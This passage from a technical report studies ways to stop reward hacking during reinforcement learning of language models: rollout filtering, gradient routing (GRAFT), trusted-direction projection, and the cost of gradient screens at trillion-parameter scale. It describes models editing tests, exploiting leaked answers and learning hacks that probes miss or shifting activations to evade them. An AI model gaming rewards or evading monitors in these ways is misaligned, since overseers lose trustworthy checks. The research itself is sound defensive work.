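2. Score every record by its estimated effect on the policy at the end of the window.
3. Remove those with the most negative scores, usually the worst 10%.
4. Return to the starting checkpoint and train again on the remaining data.

The table compares RINSE with the single-round filter across six control tasks. Each figure is a percentage of what ordinary PPO needed to reach the same performance.

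| Filter | Data needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Single-round filter | 53–86% | 75–133% |
| RINSE | 45–75% | 64–116% |

RINSE used less data than PPO in every task but took longer in two of them, because scoring and retraining made each round 62% to 128% longer. The language-model task was again to reduce toxicity in GPT-Neo 2.7B, but with LoRA and a two-round window. RINSE reached the target more than three times as fast as ordinary training and more than twice as fast as the single-round filter, though each step took about 1.5 times as long.

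RINSE can't block rollouts as training runs, because it needs data from the following rounds to evaluate each one. Like the single-round filter, it also selects for reward rather than against hacking. The difference between a rollout's immediate and later effects still matters for a safety screen. For example, a rollout in which the model only discovers that it can edit a test file may score near zero against a target for cheating, yet lead to later rollouts that train the model to cheat. Neither experiment tested such a case.

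### What filtering leaves behind

Filtering can prevent hacking if it catches every hack. *Countdown-Code* (2026) introduced an arithmetic game in which a model can pass by changing the test or the problem. For a 7-billion-parameter model, removing every hack from the supervised training examples kept hacking near zero during the reinforcement learning that followed. That filter had perfect labels and was applied before the model had learned to cheat.

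Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, compared dropping flagged rollouts with penalising them, using imperfect monitors. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with 256 rollouts per step and ten runs per setting. One monitor was a probe on the model's activations. When flagged rollouts were penalised, the model first favoured hacks that the probe had detected poorly from the start. Later the model's activations shifted, so the probe gave the same kind of text a lower score than it would have from the original model's activations.

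Dropping flagged rollouts prevented this shift entirely. But the model still learned to hack in ways the probe had always missed. When the monitor was a language model, dropping rollouts worked no better than penalizing them. In a medical chat environment, dropping worked better when Wong and colleagues also lowered the probe's threshold and used easier questions. Together these changes reduced sycophancy by 22 points, to the level seen in training without the loophole.

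Whether a monitor's errors were random or consistent mattered more than how many it made. Simulated monitors that made random errors, with accuracies of 70% and 90%, did as well as or better than real monitors with equal or higher accuracy, because random errors left no consistent gap that the model could learn to exploit.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* tests filtering with monitors that have a known gap, and proposes GRAFT as an alternative. GRAFT freezes the model and adds two small sets of neurons to every block, one to keep and one to delete later. Unflagged rollouts update both sets, while flagged rollouts update only the set to delete, with the gradient doubled. In terms of the weighted sum used for vetoes, each rollout has one factor per set, and both factors are 1 by default. A flag changes the factor to 0 for the set to keep and 2 for the set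 to delete, but leaves the reward unchanged.

The paper tests this in six toy environments using SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million parameters. In one, the model answers questions such as what colour a banana is. It earns a reward of 1 for the right answer and an extra 0.1 each for the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor recognises all of these words except "indeed".

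Across the six environments, filtering and penalties nearly eliminated the hacks that the monitor could detect, but left high rates of those it couldn't. GRAFT had the lowest hack rates after the second set of neurons was deleted. It still performed better on the real task than the original model, but often worse than models trained with penalties. GRAFT also used a fifth of its rollouts to train the permanent neurons alone, with a penalty for flagged answers, so comparing it with filtering doesn't isolate the effect of routing. Without those rollouts, task performance fell to near zero in two environments.

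A larger test used Qwen3-8B and the arithmetic game, with a monitor that recognised only one kind of hack. Penalties eliminated that kind, but the model learned another and used it in about 26% of rollouts. With GRAFT, the hack rate after deletion was 1.6%, below the 4.7% before reinforcement learning, and the model's solve rate was roughly 16 percentage points higher. This test did not include filtering.

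One explanation is that the model could keep using the detectable hack during training, so it had less to gain from finding another. This is also a weakness, because if every rollout becomes a hack, the permanent neurons have no genuine solutions to learn from. Deletion can also fail. When the researchers swapped the detectable and undetectable words in one toy environment, the model trained with GRAFT still hacked about 60% of the time.

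A gradient score could supply the flags for GRAFT, though nobody appears to have tried this. The permanent neurons in the Qwen3-8B experiment have 28 million weights, so each rollout's exact gradient for them would take about 57 MB at 2 bytes per weight.

### Whether a gradient screen would select for hidden hacks

Screening can favor subtle hacks even if the model has no information about the screen. Suppose that two hacks earn the same reward, and that the screen drops 80% of rollouts with the obvious hack and 10% of those with the subtle one. If each hack would become 10% more common at each step without screening, then with screening the obvious hack grows by 2% per step and the subtle one by 9%. A subtle hack that starts as 1% of all hacks makes up almost 90% of them after 100 steps.

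A gradient screen would create the same pressure wherever its errors are systematic, though there is one reason to expect less of it. A text monitor judges what the model wrote, and the model can reword a hack without changing what it learns from it. A gradient score estimates what the model would learn from the update, so a rollout that passes an exact screen must contribute little along the target direction. If that direction captured everything that makes the model cheat, rollouts that passed the screen would not teach it to cheat.

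A target direction built from known hacks covers only the weights those hacks use, so training can still produce the same behaviour through other weights. Many small contributions, each below the threshold, can also add up. Random errors from sketching are less dangerous, particularly if the software draws a new random matrix at each step and sketches the target again with it. This keeps the sketch from missing the same gradients at every step, but it does not correct a poorly chosen target.

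A developer could test for selection by comparing training runs with the gradient veto, with a random veto that drops equally many rollouts, and with no veto, using several seeds for each. The task would need at least two kinds of reliably labeled hack, including one that the target misses. If the missed kind grows faster under the gradient veto than under the random one, the screen is selecting for it.

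A second test would separate changes in the text from changes in the gradients. The developer would save a fixed set of hacks and score them again at each checkpoint, recomputing the target each time. Falling scores on the same text would resemble the activation shift that Wong and colleagues measured. But gradients also shrink as the model becomes more likely to produce a behaviour. At the output, a token's gradient is roughly proportional to one minus its probability, so at 99% probability it is about a fiftieth of what it was at 50%. Comparison with the unscreened run would show how much of the decline comes from ordinary learning. No study found so far has run either test on a gradient screen.

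### Constraining the whole update

A developer can avoid judging rollouts by limiting the directions in which the weights may move. Trusted-direction projection, the method that *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* proposes, first trains the model briefly on clean supervised examples and finds the K main output directions of each layer's weight change. During reinforcement learning, it replaces the layer's summed gradient M, a matrix with d rows and p columns, by

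$$M' = M\,U\Lambda U^{\top}$$

The K columns of U are the trusted directions, and the diagonal matrix Λ gives more weight to the stronger ones. Because projection is linear, projecting the summed gradient gives the same result as projecting each rollout's gradient and then summing, so the method needs no per-rollout gradients. It takes about 4Kdp operations per layer for the whole batch, which for K = 10 is fewer than ordinary training uses for seven tokens.

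The experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and mathematics problems with leaked answers. The table gives the true reward, measured without the leak.

| Method | Peak | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| Projection, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

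Under ordinary training, the model exploited the leak and reached a rewarded-answer rate near 90% within about 50 steps. With K = 1 it did not reach that level in 400 steps, while K = 5 and K = 10 prevented hacking for about 200 steps. With more directions, the model can learn more, including the exploit.

This preliminary workshop study covers one model and one kind of leak. It compares the method with two techniques that smooth training, but not with projection onto random directions. That comparison would show whether the clean examples matter or whether any tight restriction would delay hacking. Adam's rescaling can also move a projected gradient partly outside the trusted directions. A model that has to learn many new skills may need directions that a short clean run never used. The projection would block those along with the hacks, and because the method doesn't score each rollout,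 the developer couldn't tell which it had blocked.

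## Running the screen on the largest models

Most of the examples so far used a model with 8 billion parameters. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) called it the world's largest open-weight model, meaning the largest whose weights anyone can download. *Kimi K3* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 104 billion. One rollout's gradient would take up 5.6 TB in 16-bit precision, enough to fill 70 GPUs with 80 GB each. A screen for such a model therefore has to work without holding the whole gradient on one GPU.

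### How training software splits a model

Developers combine several ways of dividing the work across GPUs. PyTorch's *Enabling Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP2) in Opacus* gives a rule of thumb: dividing the data is enough for models below 10 billion parameters, models of 10 to 100 billion also need a division within layers, and larger models also need divisions by layer and by sequence. Mixture-of-experts models can add a division by expert.

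Splitting by data gives each GPU its own rollouts. In the sharded version, each GPU stores only a slice of the weights. It collects one full layer at a time from the other GPUs, runs its rollouts through that layer and discards the copy. Each rollout's gradient for the layer is therefore complete on one GPU until the software adds the GPUs' gradients together, so the screen has to score it before then. To do this, the GPU also needs the whole layer of the target direction V. Sharded training already moves data the size of the model three times per step: the weights for the forward pass, the weights again for the backward pass, and the gradients. Collecting V would raise this traffic by a third.

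Splitting a model by layer or within layers puts different weights on each GPU, so the partial inner products add up as described earlier. Squared norms add up in the same way, but the square root has to come after the sum. In the small worked example, the gradient had columns (2, 0) and (1, 1). If two GPUs hold one column each, their squared lengths of 4 and 2 sum to 6, which gives the correct length of 2.45. Adding the two lengths instead would give 3.41. Weights copied to several GPUs, such as those of normalization layers, must enter the sum only once.

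Splitting by sequence divides the tokens of one long rollout among GPUs, so each GPU computes a contribution to the gradient of the same weights. Summing the GPUs' inner products with V still gives the correct total, but summing their squared norms no longer does. If one half of a rollout contributes 5 to a weight's gradient and the other half contributes −3, the gradient is 2 and its square is 4, while the separate squares add up to 34.

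| Split | What one GPU has of a rollout's gradient | Inner product with V | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| By data | All of it, one layer at a time | Complete on one GPU | Complete on one GPU |
| By layer | Some layers | Adds up | Adds up |
| Within layers | A slice of each layer | Adds up | Adds up |
| By expert | Some experts | Adds up | Adds up |
| By sequence | Some tokens' contribution to every weight | Adds up | Does not add up |

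A cosine score therefore needs extra work when the software splits each rollout's sequence across GPUs. If the sketches are linear, the GPUs can add them and estimate the gradient's norm from the length of the sum. With 65,536 numbers per sketch, the estimate of the squared norm is accurate to within about half a percent. LoRIF's rank-1 compression isn't linear, so the software would have to add the projected gradients before compressing them.

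The scores for 1,024 rollouts and one target take 4 KB of traffic. A stored gradient or target is as large as the model, so the software has to shard it like the weights. NVIDIA's *Megatron-FSDP* lets developers shard only the optimiser's data, the optimiser's data and the gradients, or all of these and the weights. V could use the same layout as the weights.

### Very long rollouts

Rollouts are much longer when agents write software or search the web than when models solve mathematics problems. *OriGent* (2026) trains agents for hardware engineering with up to 262,144 tokens of context, and Kimi K3's developers report reinforcement learning with a million tokens. At these lengths, the ghost norm is impractical for ordinary layers because its computation includes a T² term, but the computation for the fixed-target score grows only in proportion to T.

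Computing the score takes a smaller share of training compute as rollouts get longer. In a model of width 4,096 with standard attention, comparing the tokens of a 131,072-token rollout with one another takes four times as much arithmetic as everything else. An extra matrix product in every layer adds a third to that remaining arithmetic but only about 7% to the total.

Detection is the harder problem. Under the assumptions used earlier, a 4,000-token rollout in which the behaviour occupies five tokens has a cosine of about 0.007 with the target. At 131,072 tokens the cosine falls to 0.0012, less than a third of the noise in a sketch of 65,536 numbers. An exact score has no sketch noise, but the chance inner products of the other 131,000 tokens with the target can still outweigh the contribution of those five.

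Scoring shorter pieces of a rollout would help, and long-running agents already produce them. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), once an agent's context reaches 114,688 tokens, the software replaces the older history with a summary of at most 12,000 tokens and keeps up to 32,768 recent tokens. OriGent's software turns the pieces of such a trajectory into separate training segments. A screen could score each segment without extra computation, then veto either that segment or the whole rollout. Vetoing only the segment would keep more data, but also any earlier steps that set up the exploit.

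### Several rollouts in one sequence

Training software often packs short texts end to end into one long sequence to avoid wasting computation on padding. *Rufus-Air* (2026) does this in supervised training with sequences of up to 128,000 tokens.

Differentially private training can treat a whole pack as one example. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) clipped the gradient of each packed 1,024-token sequence, which could contain several documents or part of one. This fits their privacy guarantee, which covers sequences, not documents. But a screen that rejected every pack containing a flagged rollout would also discard the unflagged rollouts in those packs. If each pack held eight rollouts and the screen flagged 1% of rollouts independently, it would reject 7.7% of packs.

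The screen needs a separate score for each rollout in a pack. With a fixed target, the software computes this score by adding up the contributions of the rollout's tokens. It can then carry out the veto by setting the loss of the flagged tokens to zero. Reinforcement learning software already has masks that do this, and Rufus-Air uses one to exclude rollouts that hit the length limit.

### Mixture-of-experts layers

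In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small network called the router scatters a rollout's tokens, sending each one to a few experts that may be on different GPUs and receive tokens from many rollouts at once. To compute a fixed-target score, the software only has to label each token with its rollout so that the GPU can add the token's contribution to that rollout's total. To compute a norm, the software must first group each expert's tokens by rollout.

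The scattering also makes separate gradients less efficient to compute. Kimi K3 sends each token to 16 of 896 experts per layer. If the router spreads tokens evenly, each expert receives one token in 56, or about 71 tokens of a 4,000-token rollout. The gradient of each of its weight matrices has 11 million entries, which the GPU would write out after very little arithmetic. On an H100, as calculated earlier, writing a gradient and reading it back takes as long as computing it when there are about 600 tokens. One of these experts would receive that many from a rollout of about 34,000 tokens. Fused kernels are therefore useful for much longer rollouts here than in ordinary layers.

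Ghost norms also benefit, because their T² term depends on the number of tokens that reach each expert. For Kimi K3's matrices of 3,584 by 3,072, the ghost norm takes fewer operations than forming the gradient up to about 1,650 tokens per expert, which corresponds to a rollout of about 93,000 tokens. These figures are calculations that assume perfectly even routing. A rollout on one narrow subject may concentrate its tokens on a few experts, which would lower the rollout length limit for those experts.

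Routing can also make the gradient inaccurate. Small numerical differences can make the trainer choose a different expert than the generation software did, so the gradient comes from a different computation than the one that produced the rollout. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) and *Beam Model Technical Report* both describe a remedy in which the trainer reuses the expert choices recorded during generation. A two-pass screen should reuse them in both passes, or it may score one gradient and apply another. Avalon-M1's developers froze the router during reinforcement learning and used no load-balancing loss. Omitting that loss also removes one way that rollouts in a batch could affect one another's gradients.

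Some mixture-of-experts runs already filter individual rollouts before the update. *Router Drift Control* (2026) ranks each response against others of similar length by how far its routing has drifted, and drops those with the most drift. A gradient screen would also need to compare rollouts of similar length, because length affects the size of a rollout's gradient.

### Low-precision arithmetic

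Large runs use number formats with 16, 8 or even 4 bits. Rounding the individual entries of a gradient does little harm to an inner product, because billions of small errors mostly cancel. Summing the products in low precision is riskier. For example, a running total in bfloat16 that grows by 1 at a time stops at 256, because the format can't represent 257 and rounds it back down. The screen therefore has to keep its totals in 32 bits, which takes almost no memory.

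Float16 has finer steps than bfloat16 but a much smaller range, so training software multiplies the loss by 1,000 or more to keep small gradients from rounding to zero. In *Zero redundancy distributed learning with differential privacy*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out that this can make ghost norms overflow. The norm calculation multiplies output gradients by one another, so scaling the loss by 1,000 scales the products by a million, and they can exceed the largest number float16 can hold. They turn the scaling off, since clipping rescales the gradients anyway. A veto doesn't rescale gradients, so a screen would do better to compute its scores in bfloat16 with 32-bit totals.

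PyTorch's *Introducing Mixed Precision Training in Opacus* found that, in private training, fine-tuning the last few layers entirely in bfloat16 reduced model accuracy, but keeping the weight updates in 32 bits or training LoRA adapters avoided the loss. No study found so far has measured how much 8-bit or 4-bit training changes a per-rollout score.

Generation often uses lower precision than training. The company Applied Compute generates Kimi K3's rollouts in a 4-bit format, which needs two GPU servers instead of the four needed for 16-bit weights. Scores computed with the 4-bit copy would be for a slightly different network than the one being trained. The method that compares two slightly shifted copies of the model would fail in this format, because 4-bit rounding would erase the shift.

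### Memory for the target

A 16-bit target for Kimi K3 takes up 5.6 TB. Standard training with Adam already keeps about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser, or 45 TB for this model, so one target adds about an eighth to the training state.

The servers can also hold the target in their ordinary memory and send it to the GPUs one layer at a time. Applied Compute already keeps optimiser data there and has reduced it from 12 bytes per parameter to a little over 8. A target needs 2 bytes per parameter, so it would take about half of that saving. Every scoring pass would have to transfer the whole target to the GPUs.

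A hundred targets would take up 560 TB, more than the training state. A developer could add several targets into one, since the inner product with the sum equals the sum of the inner products. But a rollout that scores +3 on one behaviour and −3 on another would then score 0. Sketches work better for many targets, despite their noise.

Recomputing the target takes comparatively little computation. If the target comes from 16 transcripts as long as the rollouts, and a step has 1,024 rollouts, the extra passes add about 1.6% to the training compute.

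### Waiting for the scores

The optimiser can't update the weights until every GPU has sent its scores, but large runs already have a similar wait. OriGent, Avalon-M1 and *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* all limit the norm of the summed gradient to 1, so their software needs a total across all the GPUs involved before each update. A few kilobytes of scores could be sent at the same time.

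Acting on the scores takes longer. The option described for fused kernels, which is to recompute the flagged rollouts and subtract their gradients, is less efficient on a split model than you would expect from the number of flagged rollouts. In a model split by layer into eight stages, the first rollout has to pass through all eight before the pipeline is full, so ten flagged rollouts would occupy it for 17 turns instead of 10.

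The sharded version of Opacus also adds a delay by combining gradients across GPUs in its first backward pass, which only measures norms and doesn't need them combined. For a batch split into *k* parts, it uses 2*k* rounds of communication where one would be enough, according to PyTorch. This is a flaw in one implementation, and a developer writing a screen could avoid it.

### Stale rollouts

In asynchronous training, the trainer has already updated its weights by the time a rollout arrives. *Stale but Stable* (2026) compares lags of 1 and 8 training steps on a 30-billion-parameter model, with 4,096 rollouts per iteration. Some systems install new weights partway through an answer, so a single rollout can contain tokens from several versions of the model.

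The score stays exact if the trainer computes it just before the update, includes GRPO's probability ratio and clipping in the gradient, and uses a current target.

Asynchronous systems also discard some rollouts already. *K2-Horizon* (2026) drops any trajectory with a token more than five versions old. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) argues that this wastes the computation spent on long rollouts, and instead uses the share of fresh tokens in each one. Its software also repairs groups that have lost members. A veto could use the same repair mechanism, so only the score would need to be added.

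### The largest scale reached so far

Private training offers the best record of computing per-example gradients at scale, but its results range from finished models to brief speed tests. The largest finished model is VaultGemma, which has 1 billion parameters. Google pretrained all of them with DP-SGD, in 100,000 steps of about 518,000 sequences each. This required clipping about 52 billion gradients separately, roughly 10,000 times the number of rollouts in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run. Google used 2,048 TPUs (its AI chips), each with a complete copy of the model, and each core computed the gradients of four sequences at once. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) still used VaultGemma as its privately pretrained model.

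VaultGemma's small size is weak evidence of how large a model can be screened. DP-SGD adds noise to every update, and VaultGemma's developers needed huge batches to average it out. They shortened the sequences to make such batches practical. A screen adds no noise, so it can use the run's existing batch size.

Speed has been tested on much larger models. DP-ZeRO, a 2023 system by Bu and colleagues, handled models with up to 100 billion trainable parameters on 256 A100 GPUs, with texts of 2,048 tokens. For a 26-billion-parameter model, it ran at more than 95% of the speed of ordinary sharded training. This is partly because communication already slows ordinary sharded training, so the extra work is a smaller share of the total time. On an image model with 1.8 billion parameters, it ran at 83% of ordinary speed with the lightest form of sharding and at 95% to 97% with the heaviest.

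| Work | Model size | Weights with per-example gradients | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VaultGemma*, 2025 | 1 billion | All | Full pretraining, released model |
| PyTorch, Opacus with sharding | 8 billion | 7.5 billion | Fine-tuning speed on eight A100s |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | 13 billion | All | Pretraining speed on four A100s |
| Bu and colleagues, 2023 | 100 billion | All | Training speed on 256 A100s |
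| Li and colleagues, 2026 | 70 billion | Linear layers, compressed | Index of 3.8 million examples |

Bu and colleagues also cite work from 2022 that privately fine-tuned about 0.1% of the weights of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. None of the private-training tests in the table used a mixture-of-experts model or split one example's tokens across several GPUs. DP-ZeRO's tests clipped each layer separately by default, whereas a veto needs a score for the whole model. On a single server, clipping all layers together was just as fast but used more memory.

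For LoRA, storing each example's gradient separately was faster than ghost clipping in the PyTorch figures. Eight A100s fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model with 6.8 million adapter weights at 18,311 tokens per second without differential privacy. Storing the separate adapter gradients reduced this to 17,530, or 96% of the original speed, and ghost clipping reduced it to 11,602, or 63%.

### A budget for two large models

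*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* provides most of the settings for a realistic budget. It trained all the weights of Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, using 32 answers to each of 32 problems per step. The average answer length below is an assumption. For Kimi K3, the number and length of rollouts are both assumptions, chosen to represent long agent tasks.

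| | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 235 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 22 billion | 104 billion |
| Rollouts per step | 1,024 | 1,024 (assumed) |
| Tokens per rollout | 10,000 (assumed) | 100,000 (assumed) |
| Arithmetic for ordinary training | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ operations |
| Training time per step | 1.6 GPU-hours | 75 GPU-hours |

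The training times are for H100s running at 23.7% of a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the median utilisation that OriGent's developers measured during training. Times for another model on other hardware could differ by a factor of two or more. The estimate omits the operations that compare tokens in attention, which would add to the computation for training but not for the score.

The first two designs in the next table use one fixed target. One scores every rollout during the ordinary backward pass and later subtracts the gradients of those it rejects, assumed to be 1% of the total. The other scores the whole batch first and then trains on the rollouts that were not rejected. The sketch design forms each rollout's gradient and compresses it to 65,536 numbers of 4 bytes each. The last design writes every gradient to disk at 2 bytes per entry. Where two figures appear, the first is for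 Qwen3-235B-A22B and the second is for Kimi K3.

| Design | Added GPU-hours per step | Added memory | Stored per step | Stored over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target, subtract rejects | 0.5 / 26 | 0.47 TB / 5.6 TB | 4 KB | 4 MB |
| Fixed target, score first | 1.6 / 75 | 0.47 TB / 5.6 TB | 4 KB | 4 MB |
| Sketch | At least 0.1 / 1 | One layer's gradient at a time | 268 MB | 268 GB |
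| Full storage | Mostly time to write data | One layer's gradient at a time | 481 TB / 5.7 PB | 481 PB / 5.7 EB |

Every figure in this second table is an extrapolation. The sketch's added time covers only writing each gradient to GPU memory and reading it back once, at the H100's top speed. It is a lower bound, because short rollouts also leave the GPUs that hold the experts underused. The subtraction method has never been tested, and none of the figures include idle time in the pipeline or traffic between servers.

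Each design has a different limit. Storing every gradient in full would take too much disk space. The disks might be fast enough, since an average OriGent step lasted 7.2 hours, long enough to write 5.7 PB at 220 GB per second, but after 51 such steps they would hold 290 PB. Saving the model's weights at every step instead, and recomputing gradients when needed, takes about a thousandth of the space. A sketch fits easily on disk, but noise limits what it can detect in long rollouts. Screening against a fixed target is limited mainly by the arithmetic it requires, and the main uncertainty is whether the target represents the behaviour.

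OriGent's timings show what that arithmetic would mean for a real run. Its 51 updates took 368.6 hours on 64 H100s. Generating and checking rollouts took 85.0% of that time, training 12.4%, and copying and saving weights 2.6%. These phases appear to have run one after another, since their shares add up to 100%. Adding a third to the 46 hours of training would have lengthened the run by 15 hours, or 4%. A complete second pass would have lengthened it by 12%.

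Training only adapters makes each rollout's gradient much smaller, and it is possible even at this scale. LMSYS (2026) reports a 12-hour run in which LoRA raised Kimi K3's score on a mathematics competition from 43.3% to 76.7%. Adapters are larger in mixture-of-experts models, however, because every expert needs its own. Rank-1 adapters on all of Kimi K3's experts would have about 1.6 billion weights. The exact gradient for these weights would take up 3.3 GB for one rollout and 3.4 TB for a step of 1,024 rollouts. Placing adapters only on the attention layers would greatly reduce this storage, and the screen would still be exact, but only because the experts would no longer be trained.

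A developer would also have to compare the gradient screen's compute with that of a text monitor. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a run in which a language model judges every rollout that passes its task's check. If the judge detects reward hacking, the software sets the correctness score to zero but keeps the length penalty. A judge as large as the trained model needs one forward pass to read a rollout, which is about as much arithmetic as the extra matrix product that the gradient screen needs for a fixed target. The judge will usually take less time, because it can skip failed rollouts and run on separate hardware in low precision. The difference is small enough that the developer should choose between the two methods based on accuracy.
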